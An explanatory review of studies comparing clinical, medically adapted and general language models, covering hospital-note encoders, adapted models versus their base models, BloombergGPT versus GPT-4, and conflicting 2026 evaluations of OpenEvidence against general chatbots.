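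Much larger general models did not do better. A Japanese-adapted Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.739 at best. As at NYU, the researchers fine-tuned the large model with LoRA and the small ones fully. The large model also had to label each token using only the text before it, whereas the encoders could use the text on both sides.

In German, the results favour medical pretraining more clearly. In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) assembled 13.5 gigabytes of medical text, compared with 1,482 gigabytes for the general model GeistBERT. They had few German hospital notes, so they used a language model to translate the MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, and these translations make up 39% of the corpus. They then trained one model by continuing GeistBERT's pretraining and two from scratch, one of which had its own medical vocabulary.

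At least one model trained on hospital notes beat both general and older medical models on four of five tasks. The largest gain was in marking diagnoses, treatments and medications in real discharge summaries, where the model with a medical vocabulary scored 0.847 and the best general model scored 0.791. On cardiology letters, it tied with the best general model at 0.904. Some rows in the published results are identical, so the margins are only approximate.

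GeBERTa, the general model that tied on cardiology letters, was trained on roughly 13 gigabytes of medical text, as much as the entire specialised corpus. This was about 8% of its 167 gigabytes of training text. GeBERTa also scored highest on the fifth task, classifying summaries of animal studies, but its pretraining text included that dataset.

The German models show that lower loss does not always mean better task performance. The continued model had lower perplexity on medical text throughout training than the model trained from scratch with the same vocabulary, but it scored lower on four of the five tasks. On the animal studies, it scored 0.760, compared with 0.892 for the model trained from scratch.

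In the broadest test outside English, *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP*, Bosma, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) collected 28,824 reports from five Dutch centres for 28 tasks. Most of the tasks involve finding diagnoses or measurements in radiology and pathology reports. They pretrained encoders with five different architectures on about 4 million reports from a sixth hospital, starting either from scratch or from models already pretrained on general text.

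Models trained only on clinical reports averaged 0.770 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human labels. Models trained on general text and then clinical text averaged 0.756, and general models averaged 0.734. Both clinical groups scored significantly higher than the general models but did not differ significantly from each other. The test reports came from other hospitals, so the benefit of clinical training carried over to unfamiliar writing styles.

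However, the general models in this comparison were a weak baseline. Only one of the five was trained specifically on Dutch. Two were trained on many languages and two on English, so some of the gain from training on clinical reports probably came from learning Dutch. Bosma and colleagues chose these models because developers working in smaller languages often have nothing better to start from.

### Why the results differ

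A small amount of medical text may add little to a general model. BioGottBERT, an older German model further pretrained on only 0.8 gigabytes, did about as well as GeistBERT, which He and colleagues attribute to the size of BioGottBERT's medical corpus. Tsukiji and colleagues cite another German model, trained from scratch on 0.8 gigabytes of medical text, that did worse than a general one. They also cite a Spanish comparison in which adapted models did worse. A model also needs enough capacity to benefit from a larger corpus. At NYU, adding more notes and web text improved readmission predictions for the 1-billion-parameter model but not for the 100-million-parameter one.

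A large number of labels can hide the effect of pretraining. When trained on all 362,259 labelled notes, an NYU model with no pretraining scored within 0.047 of the pretrained one on readmission in the 2026 version of the study, and within 0.070 in the 2025 version. When pretraining adds so little, the choice of pretraining text can hardly make a large difference. This may also be why NYUTron, an earlier NYU model with 109 million parameters and less than a tenth of Lang1's clinical text, had an average score only slightly below Lang1's. The near-tie in Japanese also came from a task with plentiful labels.

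Clinical pretraining cannot always make up for a lack of labels. In the Dutch benchmark, the best clinical model extracted prostate measurements well, with about 5,000 labelled reports per task. For tumour and lung nodule sizes, it had only 186 to 343 labelled reports per task and came within 1 millimetre of the stated size in just 7% to 18% of cases. Bosma and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to the number of labels and the way tokenizers split numbers.

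The difference between reading and prediction tasks matters most when models are prompted rather than fine-tuned. In a reading task, the answer is already in the note, and a general model needs to understand the language and the instruction. With prompting, GPT-3 came within 0.05 of Clinical-T5-Base on MedNLI, a reading task. Predicting readmission or an insurance denial requires information about how notes relate to later events, and web text rarely records both for the same patient. Lang1 did not learn this relationship from next-token training on notes either, since it also scored near chance before fine-tuning.

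After fine-tuning, the benefit of clinical pretraining differs much less between reading and prediction tasks. Clinical pretraining improved T5-Base's scores by 0.04 to 0.06 on the three reading tasks, and Lang1 led the separately fine-tuned Llama by 0.01 to 0.05 on the five prediction tasks. These ranges are only roughly comparable because the measures and the general models differ. Still, neither kind of task shows the very large advantage that comparisons with prompted models suggest.

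## Medically adapted language models compared with their base models

Most medical language models available for download were trained on few or no hospital notes. Their developers further trained a general model on journal articles, clinical guidelines or exam questions, which are much easier to obtain. Whether this extra training helps is a separate question from whether training on notes helps, and the results have changed since 2024.

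### Why the base model is the right comparison

An adapted model has the same design, size and general pretraining as its base model. If their scores differ, the cause must be the added training, the way the researchers ran the test, or chance. In a comparison with any other model, differences in size, age and general training data can also affect the scores.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) traces continued pretraining to a 2020 paper by Gururangan and colleagues, the standard reference for it. Other studies reported that it improved results on tasks as varied as predicting court judgments and finding names in German novels. In medicine, the encoders BioBERT and ClinicalBERT did better after fine-tuning on tasks such as extracting medical concepts from patient reports. Continued pretraining became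 routine, and a medical version soon followed each new open general model.

By 2024, general models had improved so much that the benefit of medical adaptation was no longer obvious. On a public leaderboard of medical exam questions, the general 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outscored a 70-billion-parameter medical model built on Llama 2.

### Ten medical models and their bases

Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with their base models. They extended their 2024 study by adding fine-tuning and questions about clinical notes.

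Small changes in a prompt can change a model's score, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another, so the team chose prompts separately for each model. Unless the model's developer had prescribed a layout, the team tried 11 layouts with 10 sets of worked examples and kept the combination that scored best on validation questions.

Sampling error is the other danger, because many medical tests are short. One test in this study has 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. To allow for this, the team resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the two models each time. They counted a win or a loss only when the middle 95% of those differences lay on one side of zero.

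| Questions | How the researchers used the models | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Prompted, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Prompted, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuned | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | Prompted, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Prompted, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
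| Clinical notes | Fine-tuned | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

When prompted, the medical models lost to their base models more often than they won. The highest loss rate, 56.7%, comes from only 30 comparisons, because most of the notes were too long to fit in a prompt with worked examples. Twenty of those 30 tested the meaning of abbreviations.

Many losses also came from the form of the answers, because the grading program marked an answer wrong if it named more than one option or none. When the team restricted the models to producing an answer letter, the loss rate on knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, slightly below the win rate of 16.9%. Medical training had apparently made some models worse at giving a usable answer but had not changed their medical ability much.

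Choosing a prompt to suit only the medical model could reverse a result. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its comparisons on knowledge questions when each model used its own best prompt, but won 54.5% when both used the medical model's best prompt. In one of these tests, the two prompts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". Across all the medical models, with no examples in the prompt, using the medical model's best prompt for both models and ignoring sampling error raised the medical models' win rate on knowledge questions from 9.0% to 74.2%.

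Jeong and colleagues reviewed the publications on nine medical models or model families, two of which also process images. Three of the publications did not compare the medical model with its base model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

After fine-tuning, the medical models outperformed their base models on knowledge questions, but by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, the two models in each pair nearly always tied. Both scored well after fine-tuning, which left little room for a difference. The fine-tuning used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might have given different results.

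### Unfamiliar cases and patient documents

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested models of the same generation on material that the medical models had probably not trained on. They used 347 multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from *JAMA*, along with tasks based on patient documents. The clearest contrast is between the two sizes of OpenBioLLM, a medical model built on Llama 3:

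| Test | OpenBioLLM, 8 billion | Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | OpenBioLLM, 70 billion | Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, % correct | 30.0 | 64.3 | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| *JAMA* cases, % correct | 17.9 | 57.1 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| MedNLI, % correct | 44.9 | 74.1 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| Noticing that a record lacks the answer, % correct | 1.6 | 56.3 | 62.9 | 91.7 |
| Assigning diagnosis and procedure codes, F1 × 100 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 19.7 |

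The larger medical and general models performed about equally on the journal cases, where the differences were far smaller than the margins of error. But the medical model did much worse on two of the document tasks, which a comparison based only on cases and exam questions would not have shown.

The gap between the smaller models is harder to interpret. Dorfner and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with the Instruct version of Llama 3, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, but Jeong and colleagues list plain Llama 3 as its base. Part of the 34-point gap on NEJM cases may therefore reflect Meta's instruction training. Other models probably also had difficulty producing an answer at all. Meditron-7B scored 4.9% on the NEJM cases, far below what random guessing should give on multiple-choice questions.

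Dorfner and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities a model already had. They suggested that fine-tuning might do less damage than continued pretraining, but their results offer little support for this. OpenBioLLM-8B, which they list among the models that were only fine-tuned, scored 34 points below the general model on NEJM cases, while BioMistral, which had continued pretraining, scored 9 points below.

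### Newer medical models

These results describe models built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and early Mistral releases. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and left out most of the older medical models as outdated. It included six recent ones, most of which did better than their base models.

The main score is a weighted average of how often a model beats the others. On tasks whose answers a program can check, Google's MedGemma beat its base, Gemma 3, at both sizes tested. Baichuan-M2 scored 0.552, and its base, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.500. That comparison is uneven because Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning before answering and the tested version of Qwen2.5 does not. For AntAngelMed, the paper's text reports an increase from 0.517 to 0.552, but one of its tables gives 0.487 for the base and 0.489 for the medical model.

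Baichuan-M3 scored 0.598 on the checkable tasks, just below the 0.603 of the general Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. On open-ended tasks, which other language models graded, Baichuan-M3 scored higher, 0.568 to 0.516.

General commercial models still ranked highest, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on the checkable tasks and GPT-5.2 first on the open-ended ones, where Baichuan-M3 was third. Medical training can therefore improve a model without making it the best available. The commercial models differ from the medical ones in too many ways for the ranking to show what medical training contributes.

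Warner and colleagues did not tune prompts for each model, so the objection about prompts also applies to their results. After noticing that medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, they accepted correct answers in several forms, which reduced the problem of answer format.

### MedGemma at 4 billion and 27 billion parameters

MedGemma is the best-tested recent example, because several teams have compared it with its base model, Gemma 3. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,089 published case reports in stages, including images, and asked for a diagnosis.

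| Test | Parameters | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable medical tasks, win rate | 4 billion | 0.321 | 0.378 | Warner and colleagues |
| Checkable medical tasks, win rate | 27 billion | 0.461 | 0.502 | Warner and colleagues |
| Four sets of medical questions, % correct | 27 billion | 58.7 | 66.0 | Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues |
| HealthBench, % | 27 billion | 55.4 | 54.8 | Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues |
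| Diagnosis in stages, score from 0 to 2 | 4 billion | 0.435 | 0.485 | Yang and colleagues |
| Diagnosis in stages, score from 0 to 2 | 27 billion | 0.591 | 0.606 | Yang and colleagues |

The gain on multiple-choice questions is well established, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.2 points, but it did not extend to HealthBench. In the diagnosis test, the smaller MedGemma improved in most of the eight specialties. The larger one made 72 fully correct diagnoses, compared with 63 for Gemma 3, but had no advantage in radiology, which supplied 62% of the cases.

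Medically adapted models compare less favourably with their base models on tests closer to hospital work. According to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma does better than its base model on exam questions but worse on MR-Bench, a test meant to reflect the complexity of real clinical records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that MedGemma and Gemma models of the same size answer questions about Finnish patient records with similar accuracy.

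### Losing the ability to follow instructions

The MeditronFO project shows what medical training can cost. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues assembled about 534,000 medical questions and had a general model, gpt-oss-120b, write the answers. They then fine-tuned six models on this collection. To check for lost abilities, they used IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer. The table gives the change from each base model in percentage points:

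| Base model | Four sets of medical questions | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion | +5.3 | +9.9 | −20.5 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | +4.9 | +15.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | +0.6 | +0.8 | −20.0 |
| EuroLLM, 22 billion | +0.2 | +3.6 | −5.5 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | −0.2 | +15.3 | −17.6 |
| Apertus, 8 billion | +3.3 | +16.1 | −31.4 |

Instruction-following fell in five of the six models, partly because of the style of the training answers. When the team had another model, Qwen3.8-27B, write the answers for the two Apertus models, those models recovered about a third of the loss. MedGemma scored only 1.3 points below Gemma 3 on IFEval, so medical training does not have to reduce instruction-following this much.

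Answer length and grading problems also explain some of the medical gains. The trained models wrote longer answers, which can satisfy more of HealthBench's criteria. Adjusting for length cut the four largest HealthBench gains by about half, though they remained significant. It turned the changes for Gemma 3 and the larger EuroLLM into losses. On the multiple-choice questions, the original OLMo 2 had often given answers that the grading program could not read. With a less strict program, the gain from medical training fell from 4.9 points to 1.7.

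A hospital might accept longer answers, but a decline in instruction-following is more serious. A model with more medical knowledge is of little use for filling in a structured form if its answers no longer fit the required format.

### Continued pretraining in German

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, tested continued pretraining in a language with little specialised text. They selected 5.1 billion words of medical pages from a German web corpus of 235 billion words. They trained three general models on these pages for two passes, then blended each trained model's weights with those of the original in an attempt to restore its ability to follow instructions.

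| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

These scores are averages over four sets of German medical questions, with standard errors of about 1.5 to 1.7 points. The gains for the smaller models are fairly convincing, but the gain for the 24-billion-parameter model could be due to chance.

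Results for open-ended answers were similar. A language model judge preferred the merged Qwen model to the original in about two-thirds of comparisons. Medical training raised the Qwen model's win rate against the original 24-billion-parameter Mistral from 9% to 31%, but Qwen still trailed. The judge preferred the original Mistral to its merged version. Doll and colleagues suggest that the merging method or its settings may not have suited the larger model.

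Training also made one model mix languages much more often. The original 7-billion-parameter Mistral did so in 12 of 216 answers, and the merged version did so in 207. The Qwen model did not have this problem. The judge's preferences and the exam scores both come largely from machine-translated questions, so neither measures how the models would handle a German discharge summary.

### Why some medical models improve and others do not

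Medical training tends to help weak base models more than strong ones. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that the training method of HuatuoGPT-o1 raised the score of a Llama model by 31% but that of a stronger Qwen model by only 1.5%. The German results fit this pattern. So do the results of Jeong and colleagues, in which fine-tuned medical models built on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2.

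But the strength of the base model cannot be the whole explanation, because a strong model can still improve at exam questions if the training suits it. Training on the MeditronFO data raised Gemma 3's score on multiple-choice questions by 0.6 points, while Google's training raised it by 7.3. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's average score on medical question sets from 74.7% to 81.0%, and the larger models gained the most.

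The training method matters as well:

- Continued pretraining on articles teaches a model to predict medical prose. It gives no practice in answering questions, and it can weaken the conversational habits that earlier training produced.
- Instruction data consists of questions with model answers. It teaches both medicine and the expected form of a reply. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won 87.5% of its comparisons on clinical notes, but its base had never had instruction training. When the prompt included three examples of the expected form, it won none of the three comparisons that were possible.
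- In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Baichuan-M2 used a large system of this kind to check answers. The method can reward a full clinical response as well as a correct exam choice, which may help to explain why Baichuan-M3 did best on open-ended tasks.

None of these comparisons changes the method while keeping the base model and the medical data the same, so how much each method contributes remains uncertain.

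The gains from medical adaptation differ most consistently between knowledge tests and work on patient records. Jeong and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved performance on knowledge questions but brought almost no gains on clinical notes. MedGemma's results later showed much the same contrast. Developers train on exam questions because they are plentiful, and models improve at the kind of question they were trained on.

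### Journals, exam questions and missing notes

An adapted model and its base share the same general pretraining, so equal performance shows only that the added medical text contributed little. Few of these developers used clinical notes, so equal performance does not show that a general corpus can replace them.

Medical adaptation may also repeat text from the base model's original training. Nearly all the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study were adapted using mainly PubMed articles, which general corpora often include.

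Training on hospital notes could have a different effect, since Me-LLaMA, which was trained on them, made the largest gain on the MedLingo test. By contrast, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about specialised terms.

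Leaked test questions can distort the comparison in the other direction. Both models may have memorised a question that was in the general corpus, but only the adapted model benefits if the question was only in the medical training data. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed 4,197 examples that overlapped with their tests, nearly all from public question collections that other developers also use. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of 38 models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended, though outdated medical knowledge may explain part of the drop.

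## Comparisons of finished general and specialised products

Hospitals and banks usually buy finished products, such as a general chatbot or a medical question-answering service, and published tests of these products attract more attention than matched comparisons of models. The test results are harder to interpret because the products differ in much more than their training text.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

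The best-known early case is in finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. The company assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and trained the model on 569 billion tokens of the mixture. The financial text was more than four times the size of the NYU archive, though about 80% of it came from web pages. Company filings made up 14 billion tokens and Bloomberg's own journalism 5 billion.

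BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 points on five public financial tasks, while the best of three general models averaged 54.4. BloombergGPT also had a lower loss than the general models on every kind of unseen financial document. The gap was widest for company filings, which are usually PDFs and so rarely end up in public corpora. But the general models had each processed only 300 to 472 billion tokens, fewer than BloombergGPT, so BloombergGPT was not tested against a model trained on a larger general corpus.

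A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on the same five tasks. The last column shows the best small model trained on labelled examples for each task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
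| Sentiment towards a named target | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

The last row shows the percentage of correct answers, and the others show F1 × 100. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. The BloombergGPT scores come from Bloomberg's own paper, and the two models may not have been tested on exactly the same sentences, but that could hardly explain the 35-point gap on news sentiment.

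Li and colleagues thought GPT-4's larger size might explain its lead. But OpenAI has not published the model's size or training corpus, and it also trained GPT-4 with human feedback, which BloombergGPT did not have. The result is therefore consistent with the argument from scale but does not test it.

Small models trained with the right labels still did best on some tasks. A conditional random field, an older and much simpler statistical method, was best at finding names. It scored 83 after training on similar agreements but only 17 after training on general text.

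Both models are now several generations old, but the case illustrates a risk of training a specialised model from scratch. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million and points out that such a model dates quickly in a fast-moving market, after which the company has to pay for training again.

### Retrieval as an alternative to training

A developer can also give a model specialist knowledge without training it on specialist text. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which works as follows:

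1. The provider puts a collection of documents, such as journal articles and treatment guidelines, into a searchable index.
2. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that seem most relevant.
3. The program adds those passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer based on them, usually with citations.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a new guideline is available as soon as the provider adds it to the index. Kandpal and colleagues found that models recalled a fact much more reliably when thousands of training documents mentioned it, but with retrieval, one good document may be enough if the search finds it.

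Retrieval is less obviously useful for the problems specific to hospital notes. An index could list abbreviations, but the model would still have to work out from the rest of the note which meaning of "CP" applies. Patterns across thousands of patients help a model predict readmission, but no single passage contains them.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialised products that answer clinicians' questions from medical literature. The researchers came from the University of Texas at Austin and from NYU Langone, the health system that built Lang1. Their preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), had reported a similar result with earlier general models.

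The published version used 500 MedQA questions, which imitate the US medical licensing exam, and 500 HealthBench conversations. It also used 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU's internal version of GPT at work. Twelve physicians rated the answers to these questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. They also rated Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

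| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Clinicians' questions, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physicians' ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File* for the study. On MedQA, Claude leads OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, well within the margin of error. The differences on the clinicians' questions are more convincing because all 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two specialised products. They agreed much less about individual answers, although their scores were rarely more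 than one point apart.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. The researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge, but the physicians' written comments suggest that it also left out safety information more often than the general models did. Of 33 comments about missing safety information, 12 concerned OpenEvidence, compared with two to four for each general model. Comments were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, which probably lowered its average. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or invented facts.

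### What the reviewers objected to

The first version of the study had no human ratings. It relied on MedQA and HealthBench, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, supplied the grader and built one of the leading models under test. In response, the researchers added the 100 clinicians' questions and the physicians' ratings. For HealthBench, they replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the same three models they were testing, so the reviewer still considered the grading partly circular. The researchers agreed that readers should treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence.

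The reviewer also warned that general models might have seen the public test questions during training. The researchers replied that the 100 new questions had never been public and gave the same ranking. That answers the objection about leaked questions, but clinicians had chosen to put these new questions to a GPT model, so the questions may be the kind that general models handle well.

The researchers sent questions to the general models through APIs, but typed them into the specialised products' websites by hand because they had no API access. The reviewer argued that hidden instructions and length limits on the websites could affect the answers, and suggested matching the length or format of answers across systems. The researchers declined because they considered layout and length part of what a clinician gets from a product.

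The test dates also differed. For MedQA and HealthBench, the researchers used answers that the specialised products had given between September and November 2025, but answers from general models available in February 2026. For the 100 clinicians' questions, they queried every system in February.

Another reviewer pointed to NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. The revised paper limits its conclusion to "particular tasks" and no longer claims that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial.

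OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had asked it for programming access to build a competing product and had published the study after it refused (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the results and said that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, told Spichak that they found the clinicians' questions the most persuasive part of the study. Ghassemi added that general models may have benefited from their fluent, conversational style.

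### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Later the same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result. The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. Each of 149 practising physicians saw pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one on five criteria, with ties allowed. The systems were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the NYU study had also used.

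The main measure was the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost:

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
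| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The win difference on accuracy compares how often physicians judged each product more accurate, so a difference of 25 points does not mean that OpenEvidence gave 25% more correct answers. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in the remaining 40%. The median physician took about two minutes to rate a pair on all five criteria, which leaves little time to look anything up. In these main results, physicians rated source quality without seeing the citations, so they had to rely on what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline.

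Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor results. It gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence had a positive win difference on all five criteria even when its answer was shorter.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. None of the researchers worked for the company, and the statistician fixed the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. Just over half of the respondents already had OpenEvidence accounts. On accuracy, those with accounts preferred OpenEvidence by 34 points, and those without preferred it by 23.

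In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) called this an independent Stanford-Harvard study and announced that physicians chose its product "Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined". The study does not support that wording, because it tested only three other systems and physicians never saw more than two answers at once.

### Why the two studies may disagree

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
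| Source of real questions | NYU's internal GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Form of rating | Each answer on its own, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | API |
| Web search for general models | On | On |

In each study, the real questions came from the winning side's users. People may bring different questions to different tools. Rodman, for instance, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A company can also tune its product to the questions it receives most often.

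The choice of questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the studies' results also conflicted on HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model. Feng and colleagues found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers on 187 HealthBench questions, with a win difference of 14 points on accuracy and more on the other criteria. The NYU team's use of AI graders may not explain the conflict either, because when Feng and colleagues asked the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, the models also generally put OpenEvidence first.

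The remaining possible explanations are the form of rating, the version of OpenEvidence and the way each team obtained its answers. Feng and colleagues used the API to avoid the formatting errors and cut-off text that copying answers from a website can cause. Such errors could have contributed to OpenEvidence's low clarity score at NYU. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

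Both teams let the general models search the web, so all the systems compared could look things up, but they may have had access to different sources. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network, a publisher of medical journals, licenses content to OpenEvidence. A general model searching the open web may find only the abstracts of those journals' articles.

Product rankings also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a new OpenEvidence model, Darwin, had answered every MedQA question correctly. The version in the NYU study had scored 89.6% on its sample. Scores this high mean MedQA can no longer distinguish between the best systems, and the result does not show how Darwin would compare with current general models on clinicians' own questions.

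### Why neither result isolates the training corpus

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are themselves language models with a medical search system and other additions. Their developers have not disclosed which models they started from, how large those models are or what further training they gave them. Either product could run on an earlier version of one of its competitors. OpenEvidence could score higher because of its search index, licensed journals or answer format, or lower because its underlying model is older or smaller. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones, but it similarly cautions that the models also differed in generation and scale, so the result is not evidence that medical training fails.

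Testing the effect of the training corpus would require four versions of one base model, with and without medical training and each with and without retrieval, all answering the same questions. Comparisons of adapted models with their base models cover part of this design, and fine-tuned hospital models provide better evidence about clinical notes.

These product studies also contain little clinical text. Feng and colleagues left out requests to write or summarise documents, and their sample questions, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass, are in ordinary medical English.

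### Uses for buyers and forecasters

Buyers need to know whether a product does well on their own questions more than why it does well, and the two studies suggest that performance depends heavily on the questions asked. *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes an analysis of 271 million questions that US clinicians asked the service. Treatment accounted for 33% of the questions and diagnosis for only 14%, although most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam knowledge. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions fell outside the physician's own field, where errors are harder to notice. Three of the analysis's authors worked for OpenEvidence, and the analysis did not measure whether the answers were right.

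A hospital could put a few hundred questions from its own staff to the current version of each product, remove the product names from the answers and have specialists rate them. It should also count refusals. Price may also affect the choice. According to the *Peer Review File*, in February 2026 OpenEvidence was free to verified US clinicians and carried advertising, and an individual UpToDate subscription with the AI tool cost about $699 a year. The general models cost $12 to $25 per million output tokens. None of these figures or ratings measures whether patients do better, and Ghassemi told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that for any of the systems.

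A forecaster can learn more from how a product incorporates specialist knowledge than from its current rank. Bloomberg would have needed another expensive training run to catch up with GPT-4. A company that keeps its specialist knowledge in a search index can switch to a better underlying model when one appears, so progress in general models may improve its product as well as its competitors'.
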